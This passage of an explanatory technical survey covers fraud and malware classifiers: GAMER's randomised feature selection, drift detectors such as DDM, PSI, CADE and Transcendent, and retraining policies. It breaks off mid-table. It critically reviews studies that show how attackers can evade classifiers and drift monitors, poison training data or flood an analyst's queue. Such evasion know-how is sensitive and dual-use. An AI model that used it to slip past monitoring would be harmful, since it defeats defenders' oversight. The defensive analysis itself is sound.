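The forest did less well on a public dataset of about 250,000 real card payments from 2013. The dataset's publishers had transformed the features to hide their meaning, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which ones the attacker controlled. An attacker who controlled a quarter of the features and knew another quarter, but not the rest, succeeded 64% of the time against the forest and 96% against the network. Random forests also did well against transferred attacks on Drebin but badly on handwritten digits, so a bank can't assume that its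 own forest is safe.

The simulation makes the attacker's task easier in several ways. He learns immediately whether each fraud succeeded, and his payments do not affect each other's summaries. Half of the training payments were fraudulent, and the tests left out categorical features, such as the type of shop. Lunghi and colleagues write that their attack is no immediate threat to real systems. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) uses a surrogate model instead, and reports that alterations computed with gradient methods can transfer to card fraud models that the attacker can't inspect. *FraudBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the adversarial robustness of financial risk models.

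### GAMER: making falsified features unprofitable

A stolen card comes with its owner's transaction history. A fraudster who opens or buys accounts can build a history of his own, but doing so takes time and money. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMER, a detector designed to take advantage of this. It chooses at random which features to use, so the fraudster can't know whether it will use a feature he has paid to falsify.

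They treat each feature as a game between the bank and the fraudster. Let C be the cost of falsifying the feature, and ΔU the extra profit he can expect if the detector uses it. If the detector uses it with probability p, falsifying it brings in p × ΔU on average. The bank chooses p so that this gain only just covers the cost:

p = min(1, C / ΔU)

For example, Tan and colleagues report that fraudsters can buy a newly registered account for about $21 and a six-month-old one for about $42, so falsifying the account's age this way costs an extra $21. If an older account raised the expected profit by $30 whenever the detector used age, the detector should use age 70% of the time, since 0.7 × $30 = $21. It should always use a feature that costs more to falsify than the fraudster can gain.

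GAMER contains two models. The "Completer" is an ordinary classifier that uses every feature. The "Selector" uses a random subset of the features, in both training and deployment, and includes each feature with its own probability p. For an unaltered payment, the two models usually give similar probabilities of fraud. If they differ by more than they do on, say, 95% of the training payments, GAMER treats the payment as falsified and follows the Selector. Otherwise it follows the Completer. The exception is that GAMER always flags a payment if the Completer does, even when the two models differ, because fraudsters falsify features to avoid being flagged.

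Tan and colleagues support the use of fewer features with a theorem about how much of the input space the training data can cover. Each of N training examples covers a cube with sides of length ε, within which the class and the classifier's answer stay the same. With d features and an input space of volume V, the share covered is at most

N × ε^d / V

Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 10, ε is 1 and there are 1,000 examples. With three features, V is 1,000 and the examples could cover the whole space. With six features, V is a million and the examples could cover at most 0.1% of it. A fraudster who can change features without limit then has far more room to find payments unlike any in the training data.

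This is only an upper limit, so it rules out good coverage with many features but doesn't guarantee it with few. Dropping a feature can also bring frauds and genuine payments closer together, which makes ε smaller. Sec-SVM, the malware classifier with capped weights, relied on more features, which made it harder to evade. GAMER's random selection may have a similar effect, since the Selector can't depend on any one feature that might be hidden.

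Tan and colleagues simulated attacks on a small neural network trained on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of some 600,000 transactions. The attacker had a limited budget for changing features. At the largest budget, F1 was 0.42 without a defence, 0.57 with the best form of adversarial training and 0.67 with GAMER. GAMER had an advantage because it was given the attacker's exact costs, but its average F1 fell by only 6.5% when the costs it used were off by up to 300%. These tests used general-purpose attacks, not adaptive ones.

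### A wave of attacks on a payment company

Tan and colleagues also tested GAMER on payments between businesses from a large, unnamed online payment company. Three of them work at Ant Group, a Chinese payment company. The unnamed company handled about 110,000 of these payments a day, 200 to 300 of which drew complaints from users. After 1 January 2023, attacks increased sharply and the company's loss rate for the month doubled. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detector and falsified their payments to exploit them.

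The researchers trained the models on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November to 28 January. Each payment had 302 features. The company's security experts sorted them into three groups and estimated how much each would cost to falsify, relative to a profit of $100 from a successful fraud. The estimates were $81, $72.25 and $42.25, and GAMER used the features with probabilities of 90%, 85% and 65%. (For these probabilities, ΔU is the square root of $100 times the cost. A cost of $81 gives a ΔU of $90, and 81/90 is 0.9.)

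The table shows the F1 scores for a neural network designed for tabular data (TabNet) and a model made of many decision trees (LightGBM). The adversarial training methods they tested need gradients, so they could not use them on the trees:

| Model | No defence | Best adversarial training | GAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.550 | 0.583 | 0.683 |
| LightGBM | 0.534 | – | 0.666 |

GAMER raised F1 by about 24% over the undefended models and by 17% over the best adversarial training. The paper's abstract reports a much larger average increase of 67.5% over two months. That figure comes from a day-by-day comparison between GAMER and its own Completer, which has no defence, although the abstract's wording suggests a comparison with other defences.

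The averaging method may explain why 67.5% is so much higher than 24%. Suppose F1 rises from 0.10 to 0.30 on one day and from 0.70 to 0.77 on another. The daily increases are 200% and 10%, or 105% on average, but the average score rises by only 34%, from 0.40 to 0.535. Days when the undefended model scored very low can therefore dominate an average of daily percentage increases.

The undefended model's training data also ended five weeks before the attacks intensified. A company that retrained its classifier daily, as in the experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, might have recovered some of the loss without GAMER. GAMER outperformed an undefended model that nobody updated, and many companies would have a stronger model than that.

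Outsiders can't check the result, because the data are private. They must rely on the company's experts for the cost estimates and on its risk department for the conclusion that the January frauds were deliberate evasion. The labels come only from users' complaints. Tan and colleagues also don't state what share of the test data was fraud, which affects F1. They trained with two genuine payments for every fraud, and if the test data had the same ratio, flagging every payment as fraud would give an F1 of 0.5.

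They report that GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% once the company deployed it, and that daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. According to regulatory data that they cite but do not publish, attackers moved to other payment platforms. Some of the company's gain may therefore have come at its competitors' expense.

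## How is drift detected, and can an attacker avoid the detector?

At the payment company that tested GAMER, the loss rate doubled in the month when the attacks intensified. Companies use drift detectors to notice such changes before the losses build up. Some detectors count the classifier's mistakes. Others compare recent inputs or scores with older ones, or measure how unusual each new input is. All of them can raise false alarms, and all miss some changes that help an attacker.

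### Counting the classifier's mistakes

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, updates the error rate p after every labelled example. After i examples, chance alone makes this rate vary with a standard deviation of about

s = √( p × (1 − p) / i )

DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3 × s_min.

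Suppose p + s is lowest after 1,000 examples, when the error rate is 5%. Then s_min is 0.0069, and DDM declares drift when p + s reaches 0.0707. If the classifier makes 81 mistakes on the next 1,000 examples, p + s reaches 0.0710 and DDM declares drift. With 80 mistakes, DDM would only give a warning.

ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and discards the older part. In the simplest version, the limit for parts with n₀ and n₁ results is

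√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n / δ) )

where n is the total and δ is the false alarm probability that the engineer accepts. With 1,000 results in each part and δ = 5%, the error rate has to change by 11 percentage points. (Practical versions use a narrower limit when mistakes are rare.) ADWIN can also track other numbers, such as the classifier's scores, and then it needs no labels. It doesn't show which features caused the change.

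Both methods can overlook a complete failure to detect fraud. The small scorer from the beginning raised 35 false alarms and missed 5 frauds in 10,000 payments, for a total of 40 mistakes. Suppose DDM records its lowest p + s there, and fraudsters then learn to evade the scorer every time. The scorer now misses all 20 frauds per 10,000 payments, which raises its mistakes to 55. DDM would declare drift if p + s reached 0.0059, but at these rates it never exceeds 0.0056, however long the bank waits. Because recall has fallen from 75% to zero without triggering the detector, a bank should track missed frauds separately.

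However, an error-rate detector can count only the frauds that have been identified. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes error-rate methods as of limited use for malware because the true labels usually arrive late.

### Comparing old and new distributions

Engineers can check for drift without labels by comparing the distribution of a feature, or of the classifier's scores, in two periods. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For scores, this is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of old scores at or below that value and the share of new ones.

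The population stability index (PSI) sorts the scores into bins. If r is a bin's share of the old scores and c its share of the new ones, then

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r)

Suppose 90% of payments used to have low scores and 10% high ones, and the shares are now 80% and 20%:

| Bin | Old share r | New share c | (c − r) × ln(c / r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| High scores | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
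| PSI | | | 0.081 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as negligible and one above 0.25 as a large shift. By that rule, this change is negligible, even though the share of payments that look suspicious doubled from 10% to 20%. The PSI also doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so a drop from 20% to 10% would give the same 0.081.

The KS statistic in this example is 0.1, which triggers an alarm only if there are enough payments. With n payments in each period, the usual limit for a 5% false alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(2/n). For 200 payments, the limit is 0.136, and the test misses the change. For 100,000, the limit is 0.006, so the test catches the change but would also flag a shift of one percentage point that makes no difference to the bank.

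Testing many features causes more false alarms. An engineer who tests 2,381 features separately at the 5% level can expect about 119 alarms even if nothing has changed. Harmless change can trigger alarms too. The Belgian card payments changed every weekend, so a monitor that compares each day with the day before would probably raise an alarm every week.

Concept shift can leave both measures at zero. Suppose a bank processes 9,000 low-scoring payments and 1,000 high-scoring payments in each of two months. In the first month, 10 of the low-scoring payments are fraudulent. In the second, criminals persuade more victims to make payments themselves, and 100 of the low-scoring payments are fraudulent. The additional fraudulent payments have the same features as the genuine payments they replace. The bank misses ten times as much fraud, but c equals r in every bin, so the PSI is zero. Finer bins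 or a different test on the inputs would not help, because the input data are the same in both months.

Slow drift can escape a monitor that compares each week with the one before. If the share of high scores rises from 10% to 20% in ten equal weekly steps, no step produces a PSI above 0.0011. The PSI against a fixed reference period would reach 0.081 by the end. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show more generally, in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, that commonly used detection schemes can miss drift that follows certain patterns, and they call such data streams "drift adversarials".

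### CADE: distance from the centre of a class

Monitoring drift over whole periods does not identify which files an analyst should examine. The classifier's probabilities are a poor guide to which files have drifted, because they always add up to 1 across the known classes. A file from a new malware family might get a probability of 95% for one known family just because it resembles the others even less.

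Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, measure instead how well each input fits a class. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. The training also pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart, up to a set distance. CADE then works as follows:

1. It averages the compressed training examples of each class to find the class centre.
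2. It calculates each training example's distance from its centre, and the median m of these distances.
3. It finds how far the distances typically deviate from m. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), multiplied by a constant.
4. For a new input at distance d from the centre, the anomaly score for that class is |d − m| / MAD.
5. If the lowest score across all classes exceeds 3.5, CADE flags the input as drifting.

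Suppose the compressed inputs lie on a line, with harmless files centred at 3 and malware at −3, and both classes have m = 1 and a MAD of 0.25. A file at 3.5 is 0.5 from the harmless centre, so its score is (1 − 0.5)/0.25 = 2 and it passes. A file at 10 is 7 away and scores (7 − 1)/0.25 = 24, so CADE flags it. CADE also flags a file at the harmless centre, with a score of 4, because it is closer to the centre than members of the class usually are.

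CADE recognised new malware families well in its original tests. Yang, Guo and colleagues took 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families in the Drebin dataset and left each family out of the training data in turn. CADE's average F1 for detecting the omitted family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, the predecessor of Transcendent. On network attacks, CADE scored 0.96 and Transcend 0.65.

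CADE was also tested on Windows malware from Blue Hexagon, a security company. With 10 families in the training data, it had an F1 of 0.95 and detected 153 of 160 new families. With 15, its F1 fell to 0.87, and most of the false alarms were new variants of known families, which an analyst might still want to see.

The Android and Windows tests contained only malware, so they show that CADE can tell a new malware family from known ones, but not whether it can find malware that resembles harmless software. Yang, Guo and colleagues left attacks on CADE to future work and assumed that the training data contained no wrong labels.

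### Transcendent: credibility and confidence

*Transcending Transcend* introduced Transcendent, which rejects a classifier's decision if the input does not fit the predicted class well enough. It needs a measure of how badly an input fits a class. For a linear SVM, inputs close to the class boundary fit badly and inputs far from it on the correct side fit well. Transcendent compares the new input with calibration examples, whose classes are known:

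p-value for a class = share of its calibration examples that fit the class no better than the new input

The credibility of a decision is the p-value for the predicted class. The confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. Here are three apps that a classifier has labelled harmless:

| The app resembles | p-value, harmless | p-value, malicious | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
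| Mainly harmless apps | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Both classes | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Neither class | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The last app has perfect confidence because it looks even less like malware than like harmless software, but its low credibility indicates drift. Transcendent sets a minimum credibility for each class, and optionally a minimum confidence, by trying random combinations of thresholds on the calibration examples. In the main experiment, it chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

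The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the 2014 apps. Transcendent offers two methods that need less computation. The inductive evaluator (ICE) sets aside one part of the training data for calibration and took 11.5 hours. The cross-conformal evaluator (CCE) does this ten times with different parts and combines the ten results by vote, which took about 36 hours.

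*Transcending Transcend* tested both with Drebin's linear SVM, trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the next 48 months. The table shows the AUT of the F1 score:

| | ICE | CCE |
|---|---|---|
| All apps, no rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Accepted apps, by credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Accepted apps, by credibility and confidence | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Accepted apps, by the classifier's own probability | 0.39 | 0.53 |

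The scores for accepted apps leave out the apps that Transcendent rejected, which someone still has to examine. It rejected an average of 26 apps a day, and the paper cites an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. But the dataset contains only about 140 apps a day, so a market with more new apps would produce many more rejections.

Most of the apps that ICE rejected were probably false alarms, meaning that the classifier had labelled them correctly. ICE rejected 26 apps a day, or about 38,600 over four years, while the extended TESSERACT study counted about 16,500 mistakes by Drebin on what is evidently the same collection. *Transcending Transcend* concludes that the classifier would have been wrong about every rejected app, because its F1 on them was zero in every month. But an F1 of zero shows only that the classifier correctly flagged none of them as malware, and it may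 still have been right about many harmless ones.

CADE and Transcendent can give opposite results for extreme inputs. In the example on a line, if the class boundary is at 0, CADE flags the file at 10 because it is far from the harmless centre. Transcendent with a linear SVM gives the file high credibility because hardly any harmless file is farther from the boundary. An attacker who pushes malware far onto the harmless side of the boundary could therefore evade Transcendent but still be caught by CADE.

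### Watching the rules change

Kalný and colleagues look for drift in the classifier itself. They train a small decision tree on data from each two-month period, turn it into if-then rules, and compare the rules of successive periods. Each condition in a rule adds to the importance of its feature, but conditions in longer rules add less. If the important features change between periods, the malware may have changed too. An analyst can read the rules to see what is different.

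They used the six largest families in EMBER2024, from 25,296 to 174,466 files each, and reduced the 2,568 features to ten. Then they checked whether the comparison of rules was related to the change in accuracy in the next period, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation:

| Method, for trees that separate two malware families | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree rules | 0.42 | 0.26 |
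| Rules from another algorithm, RIPPER | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Transcendent's rejection rate, ICE | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Transcendent's rejection rate, CCE | −0.08 | 0.66 |

For the decision trees, the correlation ranged from 0.09 for one family to 0.81 for another. When the trees separated malware from harmless files, as an antivirus program does, no measure reliably predicted the loss of accuracy. The best one had an average correlation of −0.22, with opposite signs for different families. Two-week periods worked even worse.

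These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Kalný and colleagues picked the best of several measures after seeing the results, and each correlation was calculated from only a few periods. The method also needs labelled files to train each new tree, so it can't give an early warning when labels are late.

They did not test it against an attacker. An earlier study with RIPPER, *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026), came closer. Kalný and colleagues report that it used an automatic generator of evasive malware to create drift at a known moment, and detected that drift with 92.08% accuracy across six families. However, the generator was built to evade malware classifiers, not to hide the drift.

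### Evading the classifier and the analyst

Most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the classifier. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that an attacker's changes depend on the classifier, and that the attacker may also be able to manipulate the detector.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests whether an attacker can evade two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. In the experiments, a neural network classifies each file and a drift detector ranks the files by how unusual they are. An analyst then examines the month's 500 most unusual files and blocks any malware among them. The attacker succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector ranks it outside those 500.

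They used two datasets:

| | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | January to December 2019 |
| Training files, malicious / harmless | 4,741 / 17,565 | 4,542 / 40,947 |
| Month that the detector ranks | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Files in that month, malicious / harmless | 2,494 / 3,718 | 406 / 3,697 |
| Share that the analyst examines | 8% | 12% |

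The attacker has no access to the company's models but knows 10% of their training data. He trains a surrogate on this data, either a neural network classifier or an autoencoder like CADE's, and uses the surrogate to compute one alteration that he applies to all his malware. He can only increase feature values, and on BODMAS he can safely change 17 of the 2,381 features.

Fooling the classifier alone was easy. The table shows the success rates without a drift detector, averaged over 30 runs. The size for BODMAS is the largest change per feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for AndroZoo it is the number of added features:

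| Dataset | Size of alteration | Surrogate classifier | Surrogate autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.25 | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| | 0.5 | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| | 1 | 100% | 95.6% |
| AndroZoo | 50 | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| | 100 | 74.3% | 73.6% |
| | 200 | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| | 500 | 98.9% | 95.4% |

(The autoencoder here is the smaller of two. The attacker chose from the 200 most telling features for the first two AndroZoo rows, and from 1,000 for the others.)

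With CADE in place, larger alterations could make the attack less successful, because they created combinations of features unlike anything in the training data, and the autoencoder placed these far from the harmless centre. When the attacker went from 50 to 100 added features on AndroZoo, his success against the classifier alone rose slightly, but his success against the classifier and detector together fell for both surrogates in the table. This combined success could rise again at 200 features, when he had more features to choose from. As alterations grew very large, success fell fastest for those computed on the surrogate classifier, because that surrogate ignores the distance to the harmless centre.

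Transcendent behaved differently. When Yang, Lie and Papernot built it on an autoencoder, large alterations worked better when computed on the surrogate classifier than on surrogate autoencoders. This matches the number-line example, where the file at 10 is far from both the harmless centre and the boundary. When they built Transcendent on the classifier's own internal representation, the combined success rate on BODMAS was much higher still. That representation does not keep the two classes far apart, so an attacker can move malware into the harmless class more easily.

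The combined success rates appear only as curves, which show these patterns but not exact rates. An attacker trying to evade CADE would also not need such large alterations. Each alteration came from only one kind of surrogate, so an attacker who optimised against a classifier and an autoencoder together might do better.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker also poisoned the training data by adding correctly labelled harmless files that carried the alteration, so that the models would learn to associate it with harmless software. On BODMAS, 100 such files were enough for all the altered malware to fool the classifier. Against detectors built on an autoencoder, adding more files could make the attack less effective, because the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them, and there is limited room near the centre of the harmless files. In one case, the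 altered malware's average distance from that centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. A larger autoencoder showed no such rise on BODMAS.

### Keeping the scores steady

Attackers can also try to avoid the statistical monitors. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, published in April, added a penalty to a standard gradient attack so that the altered malware would stay similar to the original:

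attack loss = loss for the label "harmless" + α × difference from the original malware

The target was a neural network with over 95% accuracy on BODMAS, and the attacker had full knowledge of it. The researchers changed the feature vectors directly and did not check whether any real program could have those features. They measured drift by comparing the network's malware probabilities for the original and altered files.

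When the attack could change each feature by at most 0.0005 standard deviations, a very small budget, about 3% of the malware passed as harmless. Penalising the straight-line distance from the original left this success rate unchanged and reduced the KS statistic from 0.018 to 0.012 and the PSI from 0.0025 to 0.0008. But the 3% includes malware that the network would have missed anyway, so the attack may have achieved almost nothing.

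Larger budgets show the trade-off better. Each cell gives the attack success rate and the average PSI:

| Penalty on | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5%, 0.13 | 22.4%, 0.33 | 72.0%, 0.51 |
| Change in the proportions of a file's features (KL divergence) | 3.2%, 0.10 | 17.7%, 0.25 | 52.7%, 0.38 |
| Straight-line distance | 2.6%, 0.06 | 2.9%, 0.07 | 3.1%, 0.08 |
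| Difference between whole batches of files (MMD) | 3.5%, 0.11 | 17.4%, 0.22 | 58.5%, 0.30 |

The distance penalty kept drift low by preventing the attack from working. Acharya and Zhang conclude that the batch penalty makes attacks more detectable, which was true at the smallest budget. But at a budget of 0.1, attacks using the batch penalty succeeded more often and caused less drift than those using the KL penalty. At 0.2, attacks using the batch penalty succeeded 94.9% of the time, with a PSI of 0.33.

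The PSI values in this table can be compared with each other, but probably not with the usual rule of thumb. If 3% of malware was classified as harmless before an attack and 72% after it, a PSI with one bin for each predicted class would be about 3, not 0.51.

An operator would also see far less drift than this comparison suggests, because he can't separate the malware from the other files. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, and the classifier flags all of them along with 100 harmless files. If attackers alter 72 of the malicious files so that the classifier passes them, the share of flagged files falls from 2% to 1.28%. The PSI is then 0.003. The KS statistic, computed on whether each file was flagged, is 0.007, well below the limit of 0.019 for samples of this size. On either measure, the operator could mistake the attack for a small drop in malware.

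### Raising a false alarm on purpose

An attacker may also want to trigger a false alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes how someone can insert data during a stable period so that the detector reports a change that has not happened. The company then uses scarce labels to respond to the false alarm. During real drift, inserted data can slow the classifier's adaptation or make it adapt too much.

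An attacker could similarly exploit a fixed limit on how many files the analyst examines. In the set-up used by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the analyst examines the 500 most unusual files. An attacker who submitted enough strange but harmless files could fill those places, and moderately unusual malware would no longer be examined. The researchers did not test this attack. A threshold like CADE's 3.5 would still flag the malware, but the analyst would have more files to examine.

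### What an alarm tells an operator

An alarm from a distribution test indicates that the data have changed, but the cause may be a holiday, a new version of Android or an attack. An alarm about a single file indicates that it doesn't fit the known classes, which is a good reason to examine it but weak evidence that it is malicious. The company can't decide whether to retrain from either kind of alarm alone.

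How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common harmful drift is. Suppose it occurs in 50 of 1,000 weeks, and a monitor detects it 80% of the time but raises an alarm in 10% of the other weeks. The monitor would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be real. The absence of an alarm seems more informative, since only 10 of the 865 weeks without one, or 1.2%, contain harmful drift.

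That changes if attackers learn to hide from the monitor. If it detects only 10% of harmful drift, 45 of the 900 weeks without an alarm contain harmful drift, or 5%. The share among all weeks is also 5%, so harmful drift is no less likely in a week without an alarm. A company that hasn't tested its monitor against an attacker who knows about it should treat the absence of an alarm as evidence only about ordinary drift.

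To find hidden failures, someone has to check inputs that neither the classifier nor the detector flags. A small random sample may miss rare attacks. If the small scorer missed all 20 frauds in 10,000 payments, a random check of 300 accepted payments would have only a 45% chance of including any of them.

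## When should a classifier be retrained, and what can go wrong?

Since a drift alarm is only weak evidence of harmful change, many companies instead retrain their classifiers on a fixed schedule, and some update them after every new label. All of these policies require recent, correctly labelled examples, which are expensive and often arrive late. Retraining can also make a classifier worse, either by accident or because an attacker planned it.

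### Fixed dates, alarms and continuous updates

| Policy | When the model changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | On set dates, such as the first of each month | An attack that begins just after an update has until the next one |
| Drift alarm | When a detector reports a change | The detector misses some harmful changes |
| Continuous updating | After every labelled example | A wrong label takes effect at once, with little time for checks |

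Late labels can matter more than the retraining policy. Suppose a bank retrains on the first of each month, and cardholders take about a month to report a fraud. If a new kind of fraud begins on 3 June, the bank has hardly any labels for it on 1 July, so the model is not trained to detect it until 1 August. Daily retraining would help in June only if some labels came sooner, for example from investigators.

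Updating a classifier continuously also takes more computation than training it once on a whole batch. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) note this in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* about two Android detectors, DroidOL and Casandra, which train after each newly labelled app.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, dated August 2026, compares never retraining, retraining on every new batch of data, and retraining only when a drift detector raises an alarm. The researchers used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families in the KronoDroid collection. They sorted each family by date and split it into batches of 50, with 30 apps for training and 20 for testing. Each model had to distinguish one changing family from a second family whose sample stayed the same. They ran 400 experiments, covering all 20 pairs of families, four types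 of model and three drift detectors.

The table gives the results for a neural network, with typical settings for each detector:

| Policy | Average accuracy | Retrainings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 0% |
| Alarm from a test that compares whole batches (MMD) | 93.8% | about 31% |
| Alarm from a change in how the apps cluster | 94.8% | about 42% |
| Alarm from a change in the share of outliers (one-class SVM) | 94.9% | about 35% |
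| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | 100% |

For a family with 100 batches, the one-class SVM would trigger about 35 retrainings instead of 99, and accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points.

However, the study doesn't include a model that simply retrains on every third batch, which would need about as few retrainings. Without that comparison, one can't tell whether the alarms came at useful moments. The researchers also tuned the models on the test data, describing the resulting performance as an upper bound, and picked the detector settings from those that gave the best trade-offs. Each detector received only apps already sorted into the changing family. A deployed detector would see a mixture of apps, including harmless ones, which the study left out.

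The study counts the models that a company has to train, but each of these models was trained on 60 apps and cost little. Most security companies spend more on labels than on training.

### A monthly loop with a limited number of labels

Active learning tries to get the most out of a small number of labels. In a monthly version, the company repeats five steps:

1. Scoring: the classifier scores the month's new files.
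2. Selecting: a program picks the files that the classifier is least sure about, up to the number that analysts can examine.
3. Labelling: the analysts decide whether each of these files is malicious.
4. Retraining: the company adds the labelled files to the training data and trains a new model.
5. Checking: engineers test the new model on files that it hasn't seen, preferably later ones.

According to *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024), the aim is to keep the model up to date with as little human labelling as possible.

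Chen and colleagues changed the selecting step. Their neural network learns to place similar apps close together, with malware of different families moderately close and harmless apps far from all malware. A new app gets a high uncertainty score if its neighbours in the training data disagree with the class that the network predicts for it. The score adds up two penalties, one for neighbours of the predicted class that are more than a distance of 1 away, and one for neighbours of the other class that are less than 2 away. Suppose the network predicts "harmless". If the app has harmless neighbours at 0.5 and malicious ones at 3, both penalties are zero. If the malicious ones are also at 0.5, the second penalty is 1.5, and the app probably goes to an analyst. (The full score also includes the classifier's own doubt.)

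They trained on apps from 2012 and updated the model every month until the end of 2018, using the APIGraph dataset. They repeated the experiment on AndroZoo apps from 2019 to 2021. The table compares their method with a linear SVM that selects the apps it is least sure about. It shows the percentage of malware missed:

| Labels per month | APIGraph: SVM | APIGraph: new method | AndroZoo: SVM | AndroZoo: new method |
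|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 48.8 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 43.1 | 27.4 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 27.7 |
| 400 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 21.5 |

On APIGraph, the first 50 labels a month are by far the most valuable. A classifier that was never retrained missed 38% of malicious apps. With 50 labels a month, the SVM caught roughly 80 more of the 380 or so malicious apps that appeared each month, or 1.6 per label. With another 350 labels a month, it caught only about 15 more, or 0.04 per label.

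Chen and colleagues report that their method reduces labelling effort eightfold, because it reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month and the best older method needed 400. This makes the advantage sound larger than it is, because the SVM already scored 0.88 with 50 labels and then improved so slowly that it would need hundreds more to close even a small gap. Some of the gain may also come from how the models were retrained, since their network continued from the previous month's weights while the older methods started from scratch every month. The advantage on the AndroZoo apps is much larger and harder to explain in these ways.

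Labeling the most unusual apps worked less well than labeling those the classifier was least certain about. With 200 labels a month on APIGraph, the SVM missed 21.7% of malware when apps were chosen by CADE's distance score, compared with 14.1% when they were chosen by the SVM's own uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that CADE often placed new malware families among the harmless apps, which made up about 90% of the total.

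These experiments used VirusTotal's later verdicts in place of labels from human analysts, so every label arrived on time and counted as correct. In both datasets, an app also needed many antivirus detections to count as malware, which leaves out malware that is harder to recognise. In tests by Chow and colleagues, the same type of network (HCC) did no better than Drebin on the Transcendent dataset when neither received monthly labels.

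Later results on Windows malware suggest that the first labels improve detection by a similar amount. Saul and colleagues retrained a decision tree model every month on a random 1% of the previous month's files, or about 66 labels. The share of malware it detected rose from 93.6% to 95.8% on average, which is roughly 1.3 more malicious files detected per label. They also cite earlier work on these files in which random selection did about as well as more complex methods. Careful selection may matter more on Android because malware is rarer there. A random 50 apps would include only about five malicious ones, whereas more than half of the Windows files were malware.

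A bank's investigators already label about 100 cards a day, but they check the riskiest ones because they want to stop fraud. Checking the payments the classifier is least sure about instead might improve it more, but some obvious frauds would then go unchecked.

### When a classifier labels its own training data

A company could avoid the cost of labelling by letting the classifier label new files and then training it on those labels. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, worked this way. According to Chen and colleagues, later research found that its own labelling errors quickly corrupted its training.

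Suppose a classifier is retrained each month on its own labels, and a new malware family produces 100 very similar files a month. Each new model gives these files whichever label most of the earlier ones received. In the first month, the classifier labels 40 of the files malicious and 60 harmless. The next two models therefore label all of that month's files harmless. After three months, the training data contain 260 files from this family labelled harmless and 40 labelled malicious. If an analyst then labels another 50 correctly, the wrong labels still outnumber the correct ones by 260 to 90.

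If the classifier had caught 60 files in the first month instead of 40, retraining on its own labels would have helped, and the next model would have caught all 100. Self-assigned labels therefore reinforce the way the classifier already labels most files in a family. They are most dangerous for malware that can evade the classifier, even if it labels about 99% of all files correctly.

When engineers retrain a classifier on its own predicted labels, they often keep only the labels it is confident about. This removes some errors, but not the confident mistakes classifiers make on new malware families and evasive malware. Chen and colleagues' method also uses predicted labels, but only to decide which apps an analyst should examine. The model then trains on the analyst's labels.

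Banks record undisputed payments as genuine, so a fraud that the classifier missed can enter the training data with the wrong label.

### How much of the past to keep

Engineers also have to decide how far back the training data should go. A model trained on the last few weeks of data adapts quickly to recent changes, but that data contains few frauds, so the model is more likely to overfit them. It also becomes worse at detecting older attacks. Training on several years of data includes those attacks, but the many old examples can outweigh the few examples of a new one.

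Suppose a bank looks at two patterns of payments, A and B, and 100 genuine payments match each pattern every month. Fraudsters used pattern A 400 times in January and then stopped. They used pattern B for the first time in June, 100 times. At the end of June the bank retrains, and the new model flags a pattern if more than 30% of the matching payments in its training data were fraudulent:

| Training data | Fraud share, pattern A | Fraud share, pattern B | Patterns flagged |
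|---|---|---|---|
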